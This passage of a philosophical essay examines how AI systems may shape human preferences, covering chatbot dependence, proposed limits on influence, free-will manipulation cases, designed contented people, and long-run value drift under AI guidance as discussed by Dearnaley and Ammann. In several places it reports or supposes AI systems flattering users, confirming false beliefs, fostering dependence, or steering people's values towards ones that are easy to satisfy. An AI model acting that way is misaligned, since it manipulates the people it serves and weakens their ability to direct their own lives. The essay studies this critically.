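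This evidence about use and feelings doesn't show whether the chatbot changed what anyone wanted. Suppose the lonely woman from the earlier example says that a chatbot is the only one who understands her. She may have lost interest in human friends after she began using it, or she may have turned to it because she had none. About a quarter of the people who relied heavily on Claude seemed to have no working support from anyone else, so the second explanation probably fits some of them. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow people from before they started using a chatbot, and perhaps see what they did when they had a real chance of human company.

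Her case doesn't fit neatly into the earlier table of things an AI can alter. If she knows what she is talking to, she has no false belief about it. A hedonist would ask only whether she is happier than she would be otherwise, counting her distress over message limits as well as the comfort. A desire theorist would ask what she wanted. The chatbot may give her much of it if she wanted somewhere to put her thoughts at the end of the day, but very little if she wanted to matter to someone.

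### Putting limits on influence

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran (2026) think it is hopeless to demand that AI leave people's preferences alone. In *Constructive Alignment*, they argue that preferences come in layers, from passing urges through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values. They also argue that preferences change over a lifetime and that people form them partly by using tools and dealing with others. They would let an AI try to improve a person's well-being within five constraints.

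- *Inner coherence.* It should not set the layers against each other, for instance by encouraging so much overtime that someone loses the family life the money was for.
- *Reflective endorsement.* At the end of the period, the person should not look back and wish it had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence.* The person's preferences should stay within a set distance of where they would otherwise have been.
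- *Epistemic integrity.* The AI should not worsen factual errors that affect what the person wants.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less sure the AI is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Reflective endorsement on its own would approve of the button that makes Omar adore his bare field, since he is delighted afterwards. Bounded influence is there to stop this kind of thing. If θₜ stands for a person's preferences at time *t*, and *d* for the distance between two sets of preferences, the constraint is:

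Σₜ d(θₜ with the AI, θₜ in the baseline) ≤ B, with no single term above δ

Suppose the button would move Omar's preferences by 1.0 and honest lessons in architecture would move them by 0.4. A limit of δ = 0.5 blocks the button and permits the lessons. But the sum counts the gap again at every step, so the lessons would use up a budget of B = 10 after 25 steps just because Omar remembered them. Any lasting improvement would exceed a fixed budget over a long enough life.

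The constraints also differ in how well they fit the evidence from chatbots. Epistemic integrity would forbid Claude to confirm a user's belief that the police are following them. It would do less about a chatbot that tells people they were right in a quarrel, because Kanwal and Tran apply it only to facts and exclude moral disagreement. They leave the choice of distances, limits and baseline to others, and they concede that staying close to the baseline is a poor rule for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. They list what designers would have to decide, but no experiment has yet shown that an AI could follow the constraints.

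An AI can also hold people too closely to what they used to want. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, model a personal assistant that keeps a record of its user's values and gradually pulls the user towards that record. Suppose a woman's values stand at 0 and experience is drawing them towards 1. At each step, experience closes 10% of the gap between her values and 1, and the assistant closes 30% of the gap between her values and its record. If the record stays at 0, her values stop at 0.25, where the two pulls balance. If the assistant keeps updating its record, her values still reach 1 eventually, but more slowly. This is a mathematical illustration without real users, but it shows how an assistant could hold a person back without trying to change her.

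### Reliance that people would endorse

Anthropic takes a less mathematical approach in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. The constitution tells Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate requests, and to avoid flattering them or encouraging dependence that is not in their real interest. It says people should return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good, rather than out of compulsion.

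The constitution accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can simply write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. The constitution also warns against being paternalistic or preachy, which limits how far Claude should go in overruling what a user says they want.

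This test resembles extrapolated volition on a small scale. It depends on what one person would think of one habit after some reflection, which is usually a short distance by Yudkowsky's measure. But Claude has to guess the answer, often from a single conversation, and the people who most need the test may show the fewest signs of needing it. Most of those who adopted false beliefs in the December conversations kept expressing them and voiced no regret. Those conversations took place before Anthropic published the constitution, so they aren't evidence of whether it works.

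### Approval, engagement and CEV

The recommenders in these studies optimised for engagement, and the chatbots learned largely from ratings that people gave on the spot. Their behaviour shows that the incentive to influence users exists in practice and that ordinary training can produce systems that act on it. It does not refute CEV, under which an AI would instead follow what people would want if they knew more and thought longer.

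Some of the findings even support Yudkowsky's distinction between a decision and a volition. The people who sent messages Claude wrote and then said "it wasn't me" had made a decision, but an AI that correctly extrapolated their volition an hour earlier would have advised them to wait. Those who came to believe in a conspiracy would presumably want something else if they knew the truth.

Attachment is harder to correct in this way. Suppose the lonely woman has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for five years and now prefers it to people. She already knows exactly what it is, so giving her more facts may change nothing. Yudkowsky's procedure may leave out social influences that people judge worthless, but people might disagree about the chatbot. She might think it made her kinder, while the friends she stopped calling might want to leave it out.

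## People designed to want the life they are given

Omar wanted a house before the AI pressed its button, so his old preferences can count against his new ones. Someone created from scratch has no old preferences to override, so if she grows up to love exactly the life her designer had in mind, it is harder to say what has gone wrong. Philosophers raise a version of this puzzle about free will when they ask whether a man can be responsible for something that another agent planned before he was born.

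### Diana, Ernie and Professor Plum

In 2006 the philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a goddess, Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, so the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, and she knows enough about both to predict it. She assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, inside a woman named Mary, knowing it will grow into a man, Ernie, whose action will bring about the event. Diana never intervenes again. Thirty years later Ernie thinks the matter over, judges the action best and does it.

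De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set out the argument that usually follows.

1. Ernie is neither free nor responsible when he does what Diana planned.
2. Nothing relevant to freedom or responsibility distinguishes Ernie from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic universe are neither free nor responsible.

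The argument is aimed at compatibilists, who think people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Derk Pereboom argues for the same conclusion with a series of four cases. In each, Professor Plum decides, for selfish reasons, to kill a woman named White.

| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to deliberate |
| 2 | Manipulators programmed him in advance to reason this way |
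| 3 | He grew up in a selfish society that taught him to |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic universe made him so, and nobody manipulated him |

Plum feels no irresistible urge in any of the cases. He approves of the desire he acts on, and he would have listened to moral reasons if the selfish ones had been weaker. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in case 1 and that no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters, so Plum is not responsible in case 4 either. Pereboom uses "responsible" in what the *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* calls the basic desert sense, in which people deserve blame just for knowingly doing wrong, whether or not blaming them does any good.

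### The structure of a will and its history

Harry Frankfurt rejects the first premise in nearly all such cases. On his view, people act freely when the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by, wherever that desire came from. *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (Sripada, 2011) quotes a passage in which Frankfurt says that a neurologist who gives someone a stable character and then leaves it alone need not have taken away that person's freedom, though constant meddling would. Ernie could therefore be free, and so could an addict who has taken both of Parfit's drugs and is delighted with the result.

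Mele offers a case against views of this kind. Chuck enjoys killing people, and years ago he deliberately trained himself to have no qualms about it. Sally is one of the gentlest people on Earth. One night, while she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour. The desire surprises her, but she finds that it fits everything she now values, and she kills him. Chuck and Sally have similar values when they kill, but many people would blame only Chuck. Less violent changes can prompt the same reaction. *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr 2019) describes a student, Beth, whose professor has neuroscientists secretly make her care more about her studies. She weighs her options and skips a camping trip to study.

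Mele therefore thinks that a person's autonomy depends partly on her history. Roughly, she is not autonomous with respect to a value if some process instilled it by bypassing her capacity to control her own mental life, and she cannot now shed it. This condition is negative because it only rules out a certain kind of past. John Martin Fischer, in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), argues for a positive condition, that a responsible person must have had the right kind of past.

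Bypassing can happen without a manipulator. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was as gentle as Sally until an electromagnetic storm over her house changed her in the same way. Anyone who excuses Natalie cannot be doing so because of a manipulator. De Marco and Cyr treat such cases as the standard problem for theories that put the fault in the manipulator, but De Marco argues that they are not a problem for theories based on bypassing.

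Ernie, however, is a serious problem for those theories, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass, and he then developed like anyone else. Preference shaping raises the same problem. An AI that changes the lonely woman so that she no longer wants company bypasses her judgement. But if it instead creates a woman who never wanted company, there is no existing judgement to bypass, and Mele's condition gives no reason to call her less autonomous than a natural recluse.

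Michael McKenna also thinks that a designed agent can be free. In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, he calls it ill-advised to answer Pereboom by looking for a difference between Plum and ordinary people, because opponents of compatibilism can usually invent a new victim who lacks whatever difference the compatibilist names. McKenna starts from case 4, where Plum is an ordinary person. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, so she should suspend judgement. If neighbouring cases don't differ, she should suspend judgement about case 1 as well. McKenna also points to religious converts and new parents, whose values may change radically without their planning it.

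McKenna's reply shows that we can reason through the four cases in either direction, so the cases give us no reason to start at one end rather than the other. By itself, the reply supports only agnosticism about whether Ernie is responsible. McKenna also accepts that manipulated adults like Sally differ from other people in one way. They may be responsible for what they do but not for the character they act from, since they had no part in forming it.

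### What a designer adds

Nobody chooses the drives they start with. Evolution gave people hunger, curiosity and love for their children, and few would call a mother unfree because natural selection favoured mothers who cared. If the only complaint about Ernie is that he did not choose his wants, the same complaint applies to everyone. Huoranszki argues in *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency* that people's lack of control over their own zygotes undermines their responsibility only in exceptional conditions.

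Even people who design themselves must start from something they did not choose. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) discusses Frankfurt's view alongside Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", in which a man with a damaged brain receives an implant. The implant's original tastes come from thousands of dead people, and he must decide how much to enjoy each thing.

In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer replaces the goddess with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie in the usual way but have similar plans for what he will do in thirty years. Fischer thinks their intentions are irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible.

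A rough calculation supports him. Suppose 10 of every 100 embryos Mary could have would grow into someone who performs the action. Chance would produce such a child one time in ten, but Diana can tell the embryos apart, so she produces one every time. The Ernie she picks still has the same genes, upbringing and thoughts as he would have had if he had come about by chance. She has made it much more likely that someone like Ernie would exist, without changing how he deliberates.

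A designer can still matter, because a designer can fit someone's wants closely to a planned life and reject any design that seems likely to produce someone who rebels. Evolution has no plan for any particular person, and it often gives people wants that don't fit their circumstances, such as a craving for more sugar than is good for them.

A designer can also do wrong. Even someone who holds Ernie fully responsible may feel that Diana has no standing to blame him. Patrick Todd similarly argues that a God who creates a universe knowing that Ernie will commit murder in it could not blame Ernie, because Ernie is blameless. Critics answer that God's own involvement would explain equally well why God could not blame him. If they are right, the objection to a designer may concern the designer's relationship to Ernie rather than a defect in Ernie's will.

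### How people judge manipulated agents

Sripada tested why people call a manipulated person unfree. In his first study, 240 people read about Bill, who hates a woman, calmly decides to kill her, and wholeheartedly approves of having done it. A scientist, Dr Z, had planned to raise an orphan to hate this woman and kill her. Half the participants read that Dr Z had raised Bill this way. The rest read that another family had adopted Bill at the last minute and that he had come to hate the woman by pure chance. In the adoption group, 91% agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 36% in the other group.

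Participants also rated statements about whether Bill had missing or false information, for instance that nobody had taught him why killing is wrong, and about whether the killing reflected the person he was deep down. In Sripada's statistical model, these ratings accounted for the whole difference between the groups. Another 120 people read the manipulation story with an extra paragraph explaining that Bill had learned about morality, knew the truth about his victim and had values that permitted killing her. This time 66% said he acted of his own free will.

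So people seem to object less to manipulation when it leaves the victim well informed and acting on his own values. But the extra paragraph did not bring the figure back to 91%. The statistical model is also open to dispute. Sripada measured participants' opinions about Bill's mind but did not vary them independently, so participants may have first decided that Bill was unfree and then inferred that the "real" Bill did not want to kill. Björnsson's *Outsourcing the Deep Self* cites two papers that criticise the model.

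*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments, each with 480 participants, that tested the components of manipulation separately. Each participant read a story in which one event leads someone, or something, to cause a death. In one story, a tourist on a Manhattan skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee, and the businessman jumps up and knocks over a table, which kills a man. Participants rated the businessman's free will, responsibility, blame and causal role from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged these ratings.

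It made no significant difference whether a human or a pigeon dropped the thing, whether the tourist dropped it on purpose, or whether he foresaw that the businessman would jump. Three other features did lower the businessman's rating when he meant to kill Cedric.

| Feature added to the tourist's behaviour | Businessman's rating without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| He intends the businessman to jump up | 5.83 | 5.47 |
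| He also intends Cedric's death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| He brings it about with a drug that makes the businessman want to kill | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Only the drug, which bypasses the businessman's own reasoning, brought the average below the midpoint of the scale. Murray and Lombrozo conclude that ordinary intuitions do not support both premises of the manipulation argument at once. People deny responsibility when an agent's reasoning is bypassed, but determinism alone does not bypass it, so the second premise fails in exactly the cases where the first holds.

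These results suggest that people would judge Ernie, a designed person, to be largely free. Sripada thinks that people don't seem unfree in stories where a manipulator creates all of their mental states from the start. However, Murray and Lombrozo report that Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's four cases and found significantly different ratings for each, so participants evidently distinguished a genetically programmed Plum from an ordinary one. A brain tumour also reduced Plum's responsibility less than a manipulator who had the same effect on him.

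Murray and Lombrozo suggest an explanation. Someone who intends an outcome will usually find another way to reach it if the first fails, as Romeo would find a way round a wall to reach Juliet, so the outcome depends more on the planner and less on anyone the planner uses. This fits Diana, who would have made a different zygote if Ernie's had been unsuitable. But it explains why the event was bound to happen, and Ernie's mind could still be working properly.

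Other experiments make it harder to predict how people would judge a designed society. In three experiments, *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?* (Taylor and Maranges, 2020) found that a substantial number of people did not hold agents responsible if those agents had been manipulated in the past. According to *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect*, people's judgements also depend on whether one person or everyone in the universe has been manipulated. Dr Z manipulated only a handful of children, so reactions to Bill may be a poor guide to how people would judge a world where everybody has a designer.

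Most of these stories also concern killers, and participants had to decide how much to blame them, whereas a contented person may have done nothing blameworthy. De Marco and Cyr mention Fischer's suggestion that intuitions about manipulated people are really about their lack of autonomy, and he thinks responsibility does not require autonomy. If he is right, a designed person could be responsible for everything she does without being autonomous.

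### A whole life by design

Suppose Diana needs someone to look after a remote lighthouse. She designs Ernie to love solitude, the sea and careful work, and she makes sure the job is vacant when he grows up. He enjoys nearly every day, he has true beliefs about his situation, and ships depend on him. Hedonists and desire theorists would call this a good life. An objective-list theorist might want him to have more friends, but would want the same for a keeper who came to love lighthouses by chance.

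The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas would still object. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he argues against letting parents choose a child's genes for any purpose beyond preventing serious disease. A child whose parents push her towards music can argue with them and, as an adult, reject what they taught her, but she cannot argue with a genetic design because her parents settled it before she could reply. Habermas fears that she may then be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life or as her parents' equal. He allows treatment for serious disease because parents can reasonably assume the child would agree.

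Habermas's argument is strongest when the design and the child's wishes conflict, as when parents choose musical talent for a child who wants to be a carpenter. She then has to live with a body designed for someone else's ambition. Ernie has no such conflict, because Diana designed his wishes as well as his talents. Critics add that people can't argue with genes they get by chance either, and that genes for musical talent don't force anyone to play. Habermas can answer that when your genes come from chance, no one has claimed authority over you. This is reasonable if autonomy depends partly on how people relate to one another, but it doesn't show that Ernie is any less able to run his life.

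The American philosopher Steve Petersen defends making servants who are content to serve. In papers from 2007 and 2012, he considers artificial people built to want the work we want done, such as a robot that really loves doing laundry. He argues that the robot gets what it wants, and that its love of laundry is no more alien to it than a human's love of children, which came from evolution. Its maker has not deprived it of a better life either, since that robot would otherwise not have existed.

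The last point is an instance of what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Diana cannot have made Ernie worse off, because without her design he would not have existed. Huxley's embryos, by contrast, already existed when the state began to treat them, and could have grown up to like books and flowers. A defence of creating contented people therefore does not automatically excuse conditioning existing children or leaving people with adaptive preferences.

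In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to creating contented servants. They argue that anyone who makes an AI with the moral status of a human should give it a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to explore other values. Their examples include a conscious probe whose makers designed it to be happy to die studying the sun. If its life is worth as much as theirs, its eagerness doesn't excuse them for making it undervalue that life.

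A hedonist can reply that self-respect matters only if it makes the probe's life more pleasant or prevents harm to others. Petersen can reply instead that liking a job is compatible with self-respect. A robot might love laundry but refuse to wash for someone who insults it, and Ernie might love his lighthouse but insist on decent pay. The objection applies to servants who would put up with anything, but not to people who simply like useful work. But a servant with real self-respect might resign, so a designer who wants complete reliability has a reason to leave self-respect out.

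In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer tells seven short stories, written as the memoirs of humans who somehow do what ants want. In the first, a man building a bridge for his colony stops to help kill an anteater, which gives him deep satisfaction. Later the ants begin to die of a disease. The humans have never studied disease, and they carry on with their tasks without much distress.

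Readers are likely to find this man's life stunted, since they know that humans can do science. Conitzer expects this reaction but takes no side on whether such subservience is wrong. He asks instead whether the arrangement serves the ants. In the second memoir, humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters farm millions of them and release them beside the colonies. In the next three, humans learn about disease but are allowed to act only in ways the ants can understand, or not at all, and many ants die. Designing contented servants thus has a practical drawback for their masters, because servants who want only what their masters can imagine cannot help with anything else.

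### Humanity as the designer

A designer may wrong the person she creates, deprive them of autonomy, or act from bad motives, and each of these can happen without the others. Diana might create Ernie to spite a rival and still give him an excellent life. Loving parents might design a child who is miserable. The professor who had Beth's mind altered may have sincerely wanted her to succeed.

If an AI designed people according to humanity's extrapolated volition, most bad motives would disappear. Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were would exclude spite, as it excludes Fred's hatred of Steve. It might not exclude the wish for a good servant or an ideal companion, which involves no malice and might survive much reflection. The AI that sent Stephen Grass to Mars also meant well when it made him a partner. She woke up in his cell already suited to him, though they had never met.

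Whether the designed person is wronged depends less on who designs her. Extrapolated volition starts from existing minds, and she has no mind until someone makes her. Predicting what she will want does not help much. Suppose the AI could create either a lighthouse keeper or someone who loves doing laundry, and each would rate their own life 9 out of 10. Each would approve of their own design, so their approval gives the AI no reason to choose one over the other. Under Hibbard's rule, only people who already exist may score the future, so the new people would have no say in how they are made.

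Other people cannot consent on behalf of a servant designed to place little value on her own life. If designing her that way wrongs her, it still does so when the rest of humanity approves. The hope for CEV is that better-informed people would not approve, because they would know what her life is like. That knowledge could protect a miserable servant, but it offers less protection to a happy one, because people who looked at life from her point of view would find her glad to serve.

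The theories give different answers about autonomy. Frankfurt would say that a person who endorses her own desires has lost no autonomy, whoever designed them. On Mele's condition, designing someone from the beginning takes no autonomy away, but rewriting an adult's desires against her judgement would, even if humanity's extrapolated volition approved. Habermas's objection still applies in full, because even a wise and well-informed humanity is somebody else, and the designed person cannot argue with a choice it made before she existed. She may even be worse placed than a child with ambitious parents, because the child can turn to people who had no part in the parents' plan.

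Conitzer's last memoir shows what it might be like to serve someone else's extrapolated volition. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. The narrator helps to build the spaceship. He may submit his own theory of what ants would want, though he hasn't had time to read the existing ones. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since ants that could understand space travel would no longer be much like ants. The narrator's masters bear him no ill will, and his work is more interesting than killing anteaters, but no one asks what he would want for himself.

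A humanity that cared about his wishes could design people with a wide range of drives and make it easy for them to change their lives. This would fit Yudkowsky's preference for background rules. Diana, for example, could leave Ernie a boat at the lighthouse. But she chose him because he would love the place, so if he never uses the boat, that is weak evidence that he would have chosen the life without her influence.

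## A society whose values develop under an AI's guidance

Diana decided what Ernie would care about before he existed, but an AI that lived alongside people for centuries could influence their values without designing anyone. The people it served would have their own values at every stage. Those values would change gradually, as human values always have, but the AI would influence most of the changes. Nobody would wake up a different person, as Sally did, and everyone might approve of each change as it came.

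### The hunter and the mathematician

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay posted on LessWrong, starts from the premise that people's wants depend heavily on their circumstances. A forager wants to hunt well and become chief. In another time and place, the same man might have been a vegetarian mathematician who cared mainly about abstract proofs. The essay denies that either set of values is what he "really" wants.

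Learning also changes what people want. They have less reason to watch a film they already know, and supermarkets remove much of the reason to hunt. The author therefore expects a singleton, meaning a single AI with no rivals, to form a feedback loop with the people it serves. It teaches them things that change their wants, then acts on the new wants, and the results change their wants again.

The author's example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. A man who would have cooperated studies game theory and starts to betray his partners. Either the lessons helped him get what he wanted, or they removed something he used to want. A commenter replies that game theory should change his behaviour only if it reveals a better way to get what he already wants. If he cares about his partner,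 he has no reason to betray her, and if he betrays her because he thinks rational people must, he has misunderstood the theory. This is a good answer to the card-sharp's version of the problem, but it doesn't cover a forager who becomes a mathematician, because his values didn't change through correcting a mistake about hunting.

Another reply is that CEV relies on what better-informed people would advise their present selves to want, rather than what they would want for themselves. Someone who has seen a film can recommend it without wishing to see it again, and the mathematician could tell the forager where to find deer. This removes much of the worry that extrapolation would replace people's tastes with those of cleverer people. But the adviser's values can still affect the advice. If the mathematician now thinks hunting is cruel, he may advise the forager to give it up, and someone has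 to decide whether that advice reflects better knowledge or just a different upbringing.

The reply also concerns advice from a model of a person, whereas the feedback loop involves real people who live with the results. One commenter imagines humans designing a utopia for dogs by removing their urge to dominate each other and teaching them to enjoy art. This ignores the dogs' current desires to lead the pack and eat raw meat, but they probably wouldn't complain afterwards. A second commenter warns against confusing "would not complain" with "would willingly choose". The first commenter suspects that humans, too, could be permanently content in any of a vast number of utopias. If so, their contentment would not show that the AI had picked the right one.

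### An oracle with all the answers

The essay's author also fears that CEV would spoil discovery. If an AI could answer any question, an economist who solved a hard problem would only have done slowly what the AI could do at once, and the author doubts that a Nobel Prize would mean as much. Questions would stay open only because humanity had decided to work them out unaided. Underhill lost the chance to mend his screen door because a humanoid did it for him, but the AI could spoil discovery without doing anything, because people would know that they could ask it.

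Commenters suggest that the AI could stop taking requests, or solve one problem only after people had solved another for themselves. One argues that if an oracle made life worse, an AI that cared about human problems would make sure no oracle was available. The author answers that the AI would then have to switch itself off, and that the only real solution is for people to become as intelligent as the AI. Another commenter sees no reason why people shouldn't do so, since we let children grow up.

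In a further reply, the commenter makes the objection less specific to CEV by arguing that once humanity can build such an AI, any problem people leave unsolved is one they have chosen to keep, even if they never build the AI. The commenter grants that problems would feel less artificial in a world without the oracle, and that by the time an AI noticed people wanted real problems, it might be too late to keep them real.

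How much someone loses by having an oracle depends on what they want from research. A doctor who wants patients to recover loses nothing, and a student can enjoy proving a theorem whose proof is in the back of the book. People do lose something if they want to discover what nobody could have known without them. An AI that extrapolated their volitions would have to weigh that wish against everyone else's wish for the answers.

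### A goal that moves when people do

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, described the feedback loop more exactly in 2023 and returned to it in 2026. An AI that judges by its current goal will refuse to have that goal rewritten, but Dearnaley points out that this gives little protection if the goal is to improve the world according to human values, whatever those are. The AI can change the values without changing the goal, just as someone who aims to wear the latest fashions can buy new clothes every year without changing that aim. He compares this to a self-driving car steered by a weather vane on its own bonnet.

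Such an AI might push people towards values that are easy to satisfy, and Dearnaley mentions wireheading as one possible outcome. But his argument doesn't depend on the AI trying to do this. Parents, schools and religions already change what people value. A superintelligent AI would add persuasion tailored to each person, drugs that adjust appetites, brain implants and genetic engineering. Inherited instincts limit how far a culture can drift, because each generation is born with much the same likes and dislikes as the last. Genetic engineering could remove that limit.

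People may support each change in their society's values even if the society's founders would have rejected the cumulative result. Suppose we could measure the distance between two societies' values, and that people always accept a change of 5 points but would reject any society more than 30 points from their own. After 20 changes in the same direction, the society would be 100 points from where it began, and the founders would have rejected its values from the seventh change onwards.

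The people at the end would also reject the founders' society, so the difference in values alone doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong, just as it didn't for Yudkowsky's Americans of 1800. Dearnaley worries about a future that the founders would still reject after fully understanding it, and that also doesn't match their extrapolated volition. He guesses that there is a roughly 50% chance of this, though he has no model for calculating it.

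Dearnaley also describes a single change that most people would probably want. Suppose psychopathy, which he estimates affects 2% to 4% of people, turns out to be mainly genetic, and doctors can prevent it by editing a baby's genes. He thinks he would want this too, with some unease. Psychopaths might well object, but after a few generations there would be none left, and an AI that served the values of living people would no longer have their objection to consider.

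### Where to fix the standard

One remedy is for the AI to serve only values that it has not modified. Dearnaley thinks this can rule out crude methods, such as terrorising people, lying to them or getting them addicted, because those cause damage that others can recognise. But the remedy doesn't identify a natural set of values, since every upbringing shapes a child somehow. The nearest thing to a natural upbringing would be life in a band of African hunter-gatherers, but such bands differ greatly, and growing up in one would not prepare anybody to judge genetic engineering.

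The AI could instead estimate what people would value if AI had never influenced them. But chess programs have already changed how people play chess and what they think of it. A civilisation without AI might also have had to ban it, which would make that civilisation more cautious than ours. Kanwal and Tran need a similar baseline for their limit on influence. Researchers might estimate one for a single user over a few weeks by comparing that user with people who don't have the assistant, but they couldn't do this after everyone had lived with AI for a century, because there would be no one without it to compare.

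Values from just before superintelligence would be easier to study, because people have left many records of them. But they include prejudices that later generations may be glad to lose. People today have also hardly thought about some of the choices their descendants will face, such as whether to copy a mind into a computer.

Averaging values over a long period would stop a passing fashion from taking over, but Dearnaley objects that it only slows the drift. Suppose a society's values move one unit in a random direction every decade. They will typically be about 10 units from the start after 100 decades and about 100 units away after 10,000. Halving the size of each move only quadruples the time they take to drift that far. If the moves stay at one unit but something also pulls the values a tenth of the way back towards the start each decade, they typically stay within two or three units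 of it indefinitely. Keeping values in one region therefore requires a lasting pull towards it, and the designers have to decide where that region is.

Dearnaley objects to using CEV because he reads "had grown up farther together" as partly a forecast of how a culture will develop. Small events can have large effects on a culture, and the forecast would have to include the decisions of future AIs, which no present AI could work out much faster than they happened. He expects the result to be a blurred range of possible futures, perhaps in two or more separate groups. This objection is weaker if CEV models how people would deliberate under good conditions rather than what will actually happen to them. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to take account of spread, so it should do less when the possible futures disagree widely, rather than pick one at random.

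The other objection is harder to answer. Yudkowsky offered CEV as an initial dynamic, so it does not settle which standard should apply after it hands control to something else.

Dearnaley tentatively proposes anchoring the AI to human evolution. It would follow people's current values and use their evolved instincts to break ties. Genetic changes to those values would count only if the altered people could still survive and compete as hunter-gatherers. Under this rule, the AI would have to keep giving weight to what psychopaths would have wanted even after there were none left, because without gene editing they could evolve again. Dearnaley admits that this is inconvenient. It is unclear why fitness for stone-age life should decide which values matter. Dearnaley is also uneasy about permanent anchors of any kind, because they give the founding generation a veto long after its death.

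### Would an aligned AI see it coming?

Several readers replied that a well-aligned superintelligence would understand all this at least as well as Dearnaley does, and would not let the future lose its value. One suggested that, at a minimum, it could cure many diseases, stop people from building another superintelligence and then turn itself off. The same reader thought the AI should hold people's ultimate ends constant and let only their means change. A racist who meets the people he despised and comes to care about them may always have wanted human beings to flourish, and has only learned that he was wrong about who counts as human.

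Dearnaley doubts that ends and means are so clearly distinct. The body treats thirst as an end, but most people would give up feeling thirsty if they safely could. People pay for Ozempic to weaken their hunger, and many religious believers sincerely want to want different things. His critic answers that the dieters are only weighing one benefit against another, so their real ends stay the same. But an AI that had to fix someone's ends permanently would need more than a plausible interpretation of their behaviour.

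Foresight also doesn't settle whose wishes the AI should follow. If it serves the people alive at the time, and they want a change after careful thought, Dearnaley expects it to help them. If it blocks the change for the founders' sake, its designers have chosen one of the anchors he describes. Without taking sides, the AI could still tell people where a change is likely to lead. In the example of the 20 changes, the first generation could then judge the whole path instead of only its first 5 points, to the extent that anyone can predict it.

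### Who controls the change

Nora Ammann, a researcher who has written about AI and value change, judges such change by how it happens instead of by the values that result. Most sets of values are good by their own standards, so whether the new values count as better usually depends on whether they are judged by the old values or the new ones. She illustrates her approach with three people who come to love jazz.

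Ammann compares three ways a person might come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening until he appreciates the music as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches whatever a recommender system offers and becomes obsessed with jazz within weeks. Ammann considers a change legitimate to the extent that the person directs it and can slow, stop or reverse it. By that standard, Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's is not, and Finley's is somewhere in between.

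Like Mele's account of autonomy, Ammann's account makes a value's history matter, but she also asks whether the person could change course along the way. She thinks an AI can wrong people by preventing legitimate value change as well as by causing illegitimate change. An assistant that kept playing Daniel the music he already liked might wrong him by preventing a legitimate change in his taste.

One reader compared some changes to crossing a rope bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. If you and your better-informed self both want to reach the other side, it seems odd to object that you can't stop in the middle. Ammann accepts that her test would forbid some good changes, including a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. She accepts this partly because she doubts that each person has a single better-informed self, and partly because nobody knows what that self would approve.

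Ammann's test is harder to apply to a society. Daniel can stop going to concerts, but one voter cannot stop a culture from changing, and a child whose parents edited her genes had no say. Some of the steps Dearnaley describes would therefore fail the test even if most adults approved, while others would pass. If every generation understood its choice and could have turned back but decided not to, the founders would have no grounds for complaint under the test, even if they would have hated the result. Dearnaley would still call the result a loss, because he cares about where a society ends up as well as how it got there.

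### What reflection is worth

Ammann distinguishes between replacing, adding and refining a value. In a refinement, someone who thinks honesty means not saying false things may later decide that it also rules out misleading people with true ones. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that such refinement is worth having under fairly general conditions.

Take a woman who gives "spend more time with my mother" a value of 5. On reflection she sees that she could move in with her, which she values at 3, or have dinner with her every week, which she values at 7. Before reflecting, she could choose only the vague plan, worth 5 on average. Now she can choose the dinners. Beforehand she doesn't know which possibilities she will think of, but she can expect the better one to beat the average. If *u₁* and *u₂* are the values she will give the two versions, and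 *p* is the chance that the vague plan would have turned out to be the first, then:

E[ max(u₁, u₂) ] > E[ p × u₁ + (1 − p) × u₂ ] = the plan's value now

The proof requires that she is uncertain what she will find and that reflecting has no downside. If it does have one, and each round of thought helps less than the one before, she should stop when the downside of another round would outweigh the benefit she expects from it.

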